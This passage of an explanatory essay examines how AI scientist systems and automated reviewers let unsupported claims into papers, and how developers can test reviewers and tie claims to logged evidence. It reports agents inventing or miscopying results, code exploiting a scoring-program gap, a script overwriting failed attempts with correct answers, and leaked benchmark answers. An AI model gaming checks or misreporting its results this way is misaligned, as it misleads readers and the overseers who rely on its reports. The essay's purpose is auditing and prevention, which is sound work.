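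The revised papers scored higher, by 0.26 to 0.43 points depending on the reviewer and on whether a person or a model had written the original. Li, Gu and colleagues see this as consistent with real improvements, and the 81 repairs support that view. But the pipeline revised only papers that had scored badly. A low score is partly bad luck, so some of the rise would probably have happened if the reviewers had simply rescored the unchanged papers.

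### What ten rounds of revision achieved

Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, included that missing comparison. They used 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, the main reviewing platform for computational linguistics conferences. A single model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed and edited each paper for ten rounds. In the comparison condition, it reviewed the unedited paper repeatedly. The table compares the scores at the start and the end:

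| What the editing model could change | Score rose | Score stayed the same | Score fell | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | 45% | 28% | −0.03 |
| Text, with no explicit rule for or against major changes | 31% | 44% | 25% | 0.07 |
| Anything, including inventing results | 36% | 36% | 28% | 0.10 |
| Presentation only | 36% | 42% | 22% | 0.20 |

The effect size, Cohen's d, expresses the average change relative to the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small.

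According to the study's abstract, revision can raise the scores of 36% of papers. That is correct, but 27% of scores rose without any editing. A fairer summary is that, compared with no editing, presentation-only edits added nine percentage points to the share of scores that rose and took six off the share that fell.

Permission to invent results helped less than editing the presentation did, which counts against the idea that pursuing a higher reviewer score always leads to unsupported claims. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the changes may have introduced contradictions that the reviewer detected, or that the model's safety training may have made it less likely to fabricate. The edits support the second explanation, since the model almost always added to the description of the methods when it could have invented evidence. The result therefore tells us more about what happens when a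 model has permission to fabricate than about how the reviewer would score a convincing fabrication.

Results are better for newer writing agents that can analyse data. Nguyen and Bagci had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 revise papers for four rounds under an automated reviewer, keeping the best of three candidates each time. The agents had the raw research results. In a random sample of 300 numbers that the agents had added or changed, two model auditors agreed that only 13 (about 4%) were wrong. Most of the new numbers came from new calculations, and the errors were mainly small slips, such as bad rounding or the wrong denominator.

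Access to the raw data may explain much of the difference from Jr. AI Scientist, because an agent that can do the requested analysis has less reason to invent it. But the models were also newer, and the study did not separate the two explanations. Its audit checked the numbers but not the wording, so an agent could have passed while writing "consistently improves accuracy" above a correct table that didn't support the claim.

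Reviewers did not reward accuracy either. In another part of the study, the agents revised papers that contained planted errors. Revised papers that still had about three wrong numbers each received an average of 27.0 out of 100 from a fresh reviewer, while groups of papers with no wrong numbers left averaged between 26.9 and 27.5. A pipeline guided by this score would barely favor the corrected versions.

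### Choosing the draft with the highest score

Even if revision adds no false claims, a pipeline can produce a worse paper by choosing the wrong draft. Jr. AI Scientist wrote 18 papers, six from each of three starting papers. DeepReviewer, a language model trained to review papers, gave them an average score of 5.30 out of 10. For each starting paper, a developer who knew the subject well read the six manuscripts, checked their results and code, and chose the best.

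For a starting paper called LoCoOp, the developers chose a manuscript that scored 6 over two that scored 6.25 and 6.50. When they examined the two higher-scoring manuscripts, they found more hallucinations, meaning numbers and claims with no basis in the results. A pipeline that selected by score would have kept the manuscript that scored 6.50.

This is one case among six manuscripts, and the developers do not say how many errors each contains. They also found that their choices tended to agree with DeepReviewer's scores. The case shows that selection by score can keep a less accurate paper, but we would need many more comparisons to know how often that happens.

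A simple calculation shows what to expect if a reviewer has even a small bias. The numbers are invented. Suppose a pipeline has an accurate draft and an inflated draft of the same paper, and the inflated one scores 0.3 points higher on average. Each score also contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or 0.71. The chance that the inflated draft wins is:

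Φ(0.3 / 0.71) = Φ(0.42) = 66%

Φ is the same bell-curve probability as in the best-of-many formula. The pipeline keeps the inflated draft in about two of every three comparisons, instead of the half it would keep if the reviewer ignored the inflation. The bias has this effect even though it is smaller than the noise, and a developer who looked at a few pairs of scores would probably not notice it.

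The effect builds up over several rounds. If the writing model proposes ten exaggerations that each raise the expected score by 0.3 points, and the pipeline scores the old and new drafts afresh each time, the pipeline will accept 6.6 of them on average. If the model instead proposes ten honest qualifications that each lower the expected score by 0.3 points, the pipeline will accept only 3.4 on average.

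A natural response to noisy scores is to average several reviews of each draft, but this makes the problem worse. With k reviews per draft, the formula becomes:

chance that the inflated draft wins = Φ(bias / (noise × √(2/k)))

| Reviews averaged per draft | Chance that the inflated draft wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 16 | 96% |

Averaging several AI reviews reduces the noise in the scores but not the reviewers' shared bias toward inflated claims, so the pipeline picks the inflated draft more reliably. Using different models helps only if their biases differ. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores, which suggests that the models share some preferences that people do not.

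An automated reviewer's scores for the same paper can vary considerably. Hatzel and colleagues had four models review each paper three times with the same prompt. In 40.5% of cases, the three scores were not all the same, and in 22.1%, the highest and lowest were more than half a point apart on a five-point scale.

The size of the bias is much less certain. The 0.3 in the example is similar to the gaps in *LLM-REVal* and the rewriting experiment, but neither isolates the effect of inflated claims. A reviewer that noticed the unsupported claim and took off 0.3 points for it would cancel the bias. The developer of a particular reviewer has to measure whether it does this.

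### Testing a reviewer with matched pairs

A developer can measure the bias with pairs of abstracts that differ only in the strength of one claim. For the invented classification paper, the accurate version might contain this sentence:

> The method raised accuracy on one of the three datasets.

And the inflated version:

> The method raised accuracy on all three datasets.

The sentences are almost the same length and equally fluent. The rest of the manuscript stays the same, including the table that contradicts the inflated version. The test then goes as follows:

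1. Choose at least 40 papers whose results someone has already checked against the logs. Include some with null results.
2. Write an accurate and an inflated abstract for each. Vary the kind of overclaim across the papers, so that some concern direction and others concern size, scope, cause or comparison.
3. Write a third abstract that makes the accurate claim in different words. This shows how much the score changes when only the wording does.
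4. Put each abstract into the full manuscript and have the reviewer score every version five times. Use the same prompt and settings as the pipeline, and start each review afresh so that the reviewer never sees two versions together.
5. For each paper, subtract the accurate version's average score from the inflated version's. Do the same for the reworded version.
6. Average these differences over all the papers and calculate a confidence interval.
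7. Read the reviews of the inflated versions and count how many identify the overclaim.

The number of papers matters more than the number of reviews per paper. Suppose single scores have a noise of 0.5, as before. With five reviews of each version, noise gives the difference for one paper a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(2/5), or 0.32. If the true bias also varies between papers with a standard deviation of 0.2, the total is √(0.32² + 0.2²), or about 0.37. The 95% confidence interval for the average bias is then:

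average difference ± t × 0.37 / √(number of papers)

Testing 40 papers gives an interval of ±0.12 (t = 2.02), narrow enough to detect a bias of 0.3. With only five papers, the interval widens to ±0.46 (t = 2.78), so a bias of that size could easily go unnoticed. The 40-paper test needs 600 reviews, five for each of the three versions of every paper.

If the inflated versions score clearly higher than both the accurate and the reworded ones, the reviewer rewards overclaiming, and the pipeline should not select papers by its score. If the inflated and reworded versions both score higher by the same amount, the reviewer may just prefer the new phrasing. A good reviewer should score the inflated version lower when the paper's own table contradicts it, so a difference near zero is not a passing result. The developer should also check each kind of overclaim separately, because a reviewer might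 catch a false claim about "all three datasets" but miss an unsupported explanation, which the overall average would not show.

A test like this also needs a check that the reviewer responds to evidence at all. Nguyen and Bagci used the versions without experiments or tables for this check. They had decided beforehand to count a reviewer in their main test only if removing the evidence lowered its score by at least 10 points. None of the three reviewers met that standard, so Nguyen and Bagci reported the main test as inconclusive. A developer can run the same check with stripped versions of a few papers. If the score barely falls, a small difference between the scores for the accurate and inflated abstracts is only weak evidence that the reviewer checked the claim.

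The result applies only to the model and prompt that the developer tested. In *Review Arcade*, GPT-5.4-mini's scores for accepted papers differed from the human average by 0.58 points with its best prompt, but by 0.88 on average across the five prompts. A developer who changes the model or prompt should therefore run the matched pairs again, and keep some pairs out of any prompt tuning for use in the final test.

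## Building a system whose claims stay within its results

A reviewer who sees only the manuscript can't keep a paper's claims within its evidence, so developers have to prevent most overclaiming before review. They can intervene when the system plans, runs experiments, makes tables and figures, writes, or checks the draft.

### Fixing the measure and the selection rule before the runs

A system that decides what counts as success after seeing its results can usually find a result that qualifies. The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, measures and analysis before collecting data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a template for studies in which AI agents are the experimental subjects. Most of the template also applies to AI scientist systems, which have much the same freedom to make these choices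 as the researchers who run such studies.

Vaccaro shows how much that freedom matters by simulating anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and data handling. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present their agreement as a robustness check.

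The template asks for exact model versions and settings, the full text of every prompt, the main measure, the statistical test, the decision rule and the rules for excluding data. It also asks how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand. For the invented classification paper, a plan could be as short as this:

```
Main measure:    mean test accuracy over datasets A, B and C
Variants:        at most 20, with 3 seeds each
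Selection rule:  highest mean validation accuracy
Final test:      chosen variant and baseline, 5 new seeds each
Claim rule:      write "improves accuracy" only if the 95% interval
                 for the mean change lies above zero
```

This plan guards against selective reporting and a late switch to a more flattering measure, but the program has to enforce it. In the two systems that Luo and colleagues tested, the step that picked a winner had access to test scores and used them, so the developer should withhold those scores until the choice is final. The agent should be able to add dated amendments with reasons, but not edit the plan itself.

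The main drawback is the extra computing, since the plan above needs 210 training runs and the invented system needed at most 63. Registering a plan also means the system has to report an unexpected finding as exploratory, even a good one. And it can't stop an agent from running the whole experiment first and then registering the version that worked, which is tempting when a run costs pennies. Only a complete record of the runs would reveal that.

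### Recording every attempt

The program that launches experiments should log each run before it starts, so that the record includes crashed and abandoned runs. Each entry needs the code version, settings, seed, data and outcome. The agents should not control this record. *Symposium* (2026) describes a framework for small scientific communities that keeps the lasting history of the work separate from the agents that use it, partly so that researchers can judge how far to trust an agent's output.

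Storing the record costs little, but reading it takes time. The record also excludes anything that happens outside the launcher, such as a person restarting in a new project. Recorded attempts can still go unreported. Fable 5's transcripts clearly showed its reruns, but its write-up barely mentioned them, so the number of attempts in the paper should come from the record, not from the writing model.

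Ding and colleagues checked what the developers of 24 research systems disclose:

| Disclosure | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 | 83% |
| Prompts | 17 | 71% |
| Number of attempts and how the result was selected | 16 | 67% |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 | 38% |

These rates describe developers' papers about their systems, not the papers the systems write. For example, the 2025 Sakana system counts as disclosing its selection, but a manuscript it produces can still leave out the failed variants. The 67% is approximate, since a second coder, working only from abstracts, agreed with the first on this item for six of ten systems. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code runs.

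Their survey includes a reporting checklist for reviewers, which pairs each disclosure with the failure it addresses and the minimum evidence a reviewer should accept. Setting a minimum is useful because vague disclosures are easy to write. For example, "we explored several variants" could mean three attempts or three hundred, so a sensible minimum for disclosing the number of attempts would be the run log.

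### Filling tables and plots from the result files

If the writing model never types a result, it can't invent or miscopy one. The manuscript can contain placeholders such as `{{accuracy/A/new_method}}`, which a script replaces with values from the result files. The same script can build the tables. If each measure is also marked as higher-is-better or lower-is-better, the script can choose between verbs such as "improved" and "worsened", so a rise in KL divergence won't be reported as an improvement.

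In the *ScientistOne* reruns, seven of 12 papers by the 2025 Sakana system had reported a score that did not match. In four of the seven, the writing model had taken the score from a different stage of the search. One paper gave 25.39, a figure from an ablation experiment, when the chosen program had scored 22.79. Another reported a score 4.7% too low, so the errors were not always flattering. A placeholder linked to the chosen program's score would have prevented the four errors that came from the wrong stage.

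The developer can write a small set of plotting functions that start bars at zero, draw every planned condition, and add the number of runs and the meaning of the error bars to the caption. Someone has to maintain these functions, and unusual data will need exceptions, which should be recorded. Image generators are unsuitable for plotting results because a plot must be drawn from the data. The report writer in XCientist, a system described in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, uses an image generator to draw figures from a text description, which may be fine for a diagram of a method.

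Generating numbers directly from result files still allows misattribution, because a placeholder can point to the wrong file. It also doesn't check the surrounding text, so the phrase "consistently improves accuracy" could appear above a correctly generated table that doesn't support it.

### XCientist: linking ideas, code and conclusions

The next choice is to attach each claim to its evidence. XCientist does this with an evidence graph and validation contracts.

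The evidence graph is a database built from nearly 50,000 computer science papers. It stores each paper's methods, components, limitations, baselines, datasets and test conditions, along with passages copied from the paper. XCientist uses it both to propose an idea and to plan the experiment, so the baseline and test conditions can come from the same sources as the idea.

A validation contract states what a stage of work may read and change, which files it must produce and what counts as finished. One agent does the work and another inspects the files. A written progress report is not enough for the stage to pass. For ablations, the contract requires one experiment per component of the method, and the system can't mark a study as fully validated if any of these experiments is missing.

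In one study, XCientist built a memory system for language models that raised a measure of answer quality from 0.306 to 0.391 and used 64% less text per question. Some tests of its individual components were missing, so the results supported a claim about the whole system but not about which part produced the gain.

XCientist's developers define *claim drift* as an unresolved mismatch between a claim that the system presents as supported and the evidence it cites for that claim. They look for it in three places:

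- Evidence to idea: does the cited source support the reasoning behind the design?
- Idea to implementation: did the system test the design that the paper describes?
- Experiment to claim: do the completed experiments support the conclusion's cause, scope and certainty?

In a traffic-forecasting study, XCientist was supposed to add a correction to an existing model, but its first program replaced the model. Reporting that program's score as a test of the correction would have been claim drift. A plan can change without claim drift if the description and conclusion change with it.

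The developers then audited XCientist and three other systems on three research tasks, using this measure:

audit claim drift rate = (mismatched claims + unverifiable claims) / all claims that need the link

XCientist's rates ranged from 3.6% (1 of 28) to 16.7% (6 of 36), and were lower than each other system's in all nine comparisons. But the measure counts a missing record the same as a confirmed mismatch, and most of XCientist's advantage came from having fewer missing records. The published counts make it possible to separate the two. The last two columns add the results of a wider search, in which GPT-6 Astra looked for more evidence on every claim that the first audit could not settle:

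| System | Claim records | Mismatched at first | Unverifiable at first | Mismatched after wider search | Still unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCientist | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7.2%) | 4 (1.1%) | 3 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50.5%) | 9 (8.1%) | 9 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (58.6%) | 16 (14.4%) | 9 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (41.8%) | 23 (18.9%) | 7 |

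At first, EvoScientist and XCientist had almost the same rate of confirmed mismatches. The difference appeared only after closer checking, which is a good reason not to assume that an unverifiable claim is probably correct.

We can't conclude that the graph or the contracts caused the difference. The systems made different claims, the audit did not test XCientist with either one removed, and the developers were auditing their own system. Human reviewers also changed 6 of 20 selected labels, five of them because they found evidence that the automated audit had lacked. The approach also requires more work, because each stage needs a second agent and each component needs its own experiment. A complete record can still lead to a wrong conclusion if the experiment was a poor test.

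### ScientistOne: checking claims during writing

*ScientistOne* describes a Google system of the same name. Under the system's Chain-of-Evidence rule, every claim must trace back through recorded evidence to a source. A number must lead to a recorded output, a description of the method to the code, a citation to a real paper that matches how it is described, and a conclusion to the claims it depends on.

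The system applies this rule before it writes any finished prose:

1. It drafts an outline in which each factual claim has a tag pointing to a log line, score file, ablation result or reference.
2. A program checks the tags, including whether the reported score matches the best run.
3. A language model looks for overclaims, contradictions, missing comparisons and unfair baselines.
4. Another model call softens or removes the claims that failed. Steps 2 to 4 can repeat once.
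5. The system writes the paper, and a claim verifier checks the new sentences against their tags, because paraphrasing can strengthen a claim. The system then rewrites or deletes those that fail.

Across 15 papers, the verifier passed 627 of 639 numerical claims (98%). But it accepts differences of up to 5%, which is too loose for many machine learning results. In the invented paper, the two methods differ by less than 2% on every dataset, so a draft that swapped their accuracies could pass. A better rule would allow only for rounding, so that 79.0 matches values from 78.95 to 79.05. ScientistOne also strips the tags from the finished paper. A developer who does the same should publish the tags in a separate file so that readers keep the links.

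The verifier is worse at checking descriptions than numbers. Some drafts kept exaggerated descriptions such as "near-optimal", which no single number could disprove. One paper described an evolutionary search guided by a language model, but its code followed fixed routing rules and never called a language model.

The developers compared ScientistOne with four other systems, each of which wrote 15 papers. They reran the solutions behind 12 papers per system, leaving out a task whose score depended on the computer's speed:

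| System | Papers whose score matched the rerun |
|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 |

The two lowest rates, both 42%, have different explanations. Some of AutoResearchClaw's failures came from missing helper files or a different version of the scoring program, so not all of them show that the paper misreported its result.

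This was another audit by a system's own developers, and the rerun tests something close to what ScientistOne already enforces while writing. Even a score of 12 out of 12 is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 25%, by the rule of thumb for samples with no observed failures. The developers also adapted the other systems to tasks those systems were not designed for, which required extensive changes to the Sakana prompts.

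Their audit reports that ScientistOne never broke a task's rules, but it counted a violation only when a majority of the five model judges flagged it. According to a footnote, the code behind one ScientistOne paper exploited a gap in the scoring program, and only one judge flagged it. A DeepScientist paper used the same trick and went uncounted for the same reason, so the audit treated the two systems evenly.

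### A ledger for 936 agents

In a much larger experiment, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories shared a preprint server for twelve weeks and wrote 936 studies. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises the preprint about the experiment, which the research platform alphaXiv led. The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. When other agents recomputed headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

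In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own work before publishing it, making 32 corrections in total. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, so the agents were willing to publish negative results.

They were much worse at interpreting those results. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none. A journal the agents ran flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. Agents also presented a plot of thousands of rate-limit errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement, though these errors occur when a program sends requests too quickly. A ledger would not catch this, because every number in such a plot can be correct.

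Among the checkers the journal tested, referees that read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. A system that revised its papers to satisfy these referees could do better by hiding a weakness than by admitting it.

Checkers that used the code were more informative. While the referees were unavailable, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious mismatch between the code and the paper's claims in each. One script had overwritten failed attempts with the right answer. The editor's warning prompted another agent to audit its own submission, where it found leaked benchmark answers. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, a result that was not significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

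A guest editor then turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. Major criticisms overturned the paper's headline conclusion in 77 of 156 cases (49%), and minor ones in 24 of 120 (20%). Because about half of even the major criticisms did not overturn the conclusion, a checker should test a referee's criticism before deciding whether to delete the claim.

Reports of the experiment should also be checked for claims that go beyond its results. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026), the agents produced more rigorous research than humans. Maier adds that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, and that papers from the other 34 did not differ significantly from human ones. The judges were two Gemini models that read only the text. Such judges may be unreliable, since all 21 text-only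 set-ups tested in the experiment failed a basic check with scrambled words.

### Making agents try to refute their own claims

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) propose that every claim from an agent's data analysis come with a serious attempt to refute it. They argue that an agent that can produce a persuasive analysis with almost no effort can produce refutations just as easily. Under their proposal, a claim would remain a hypothesis until an experiment confirmed it.

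In a demonstration of the danger, two agents analyzed the same US health survey. One had to find that people with more vitamin D had fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no relationship. Both succeeded using defensible methods. The first reported that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower for each 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (95% interval −0.068 to −0.023). The second reported no association, with an estimate of +0.0005 points per 1 nmol/L.

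The two results use different units, which makes them look further apart than they are. On the first agent's scale, the second estimate is +0.005, with an interval from −0.050 to +0.060. The conclusions conflict, but that interval includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect the first one found. An agent assigned to refute "no association" should have caught this.

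Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, a 2025 system that tests a series of consequences a hypothesis should have. It converts each p-value into an e-value, a score that averages at most 1 when there is no effect. One standard conversion is:

e = 1 / (2√p)

The scores from successive tests multiply. Two tests with p-values of 0.01 each score 5, so their product is 25. If there is no effect, the chance that the running product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the agent may stop at any point without producing extra false positives. This works only if the product includes every test, which again requires a full record of attempts.

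POPPER analyses existing databases, so it can't run a new experiment to decide between two explanations. Refutation can also fail because the agent chooses easy tests, or because the writer and checker share a blind spot. Maier reports that shared model families caused this last problem among the 936 agents. A checker built on a different model, with access to the code and logs, is better. It should be able to weaken or remove a claim without the writer's consent, but only if it names the result that the claim exceeds. Otherwise it could make every paper so cautious that readers learn nothing from it.

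### The invented paper, corrected

The invented abstract claimed that the method "consistently improves accuracy". Suppose the logs show that the system chose its variant by test accuracy on dataset A. A system with the safeguards above could take the accuracies from the result files, the number of variants from the run record and the selection rule from the logs. The checker would remove "consistently improves" and require the last three sentences:

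> We compared a new classification method with a baseline on three datasets. We tried twenty variants of the method and one version of the baseline, and we report the variant with the highest test accuracy on dataset A. In one run per dataset, its accuracy was 1.0 percentage point above the baseline on A (79.0% against 78.0%), 0.1 below it on B and 1.1 below it on C. The mean change was −0.07 points. Because we selected the variant by its score on A, the gain there is probably too high. With single runs, we cannot distinguish any of these differences from chance, so we have not shown that the method improves accuracy.

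The original figure showed only dataset A, with bars on an axis that started at 77. Its replacement plots the change on all three datasets on one scale, with this caption:

> Compared with the baseline, the new method changed test accuracy by +1.0 percentage points on dataset A, −0.1 on B and −1.1 on C. Each value compares one run of each method, so we show no error bars. We chose this variant from twenty based on its test accuracy on A.

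According to the earlier calculation, a stronger claim about dataset A would need about eleven new runs of each method on test examples not used in the selection.
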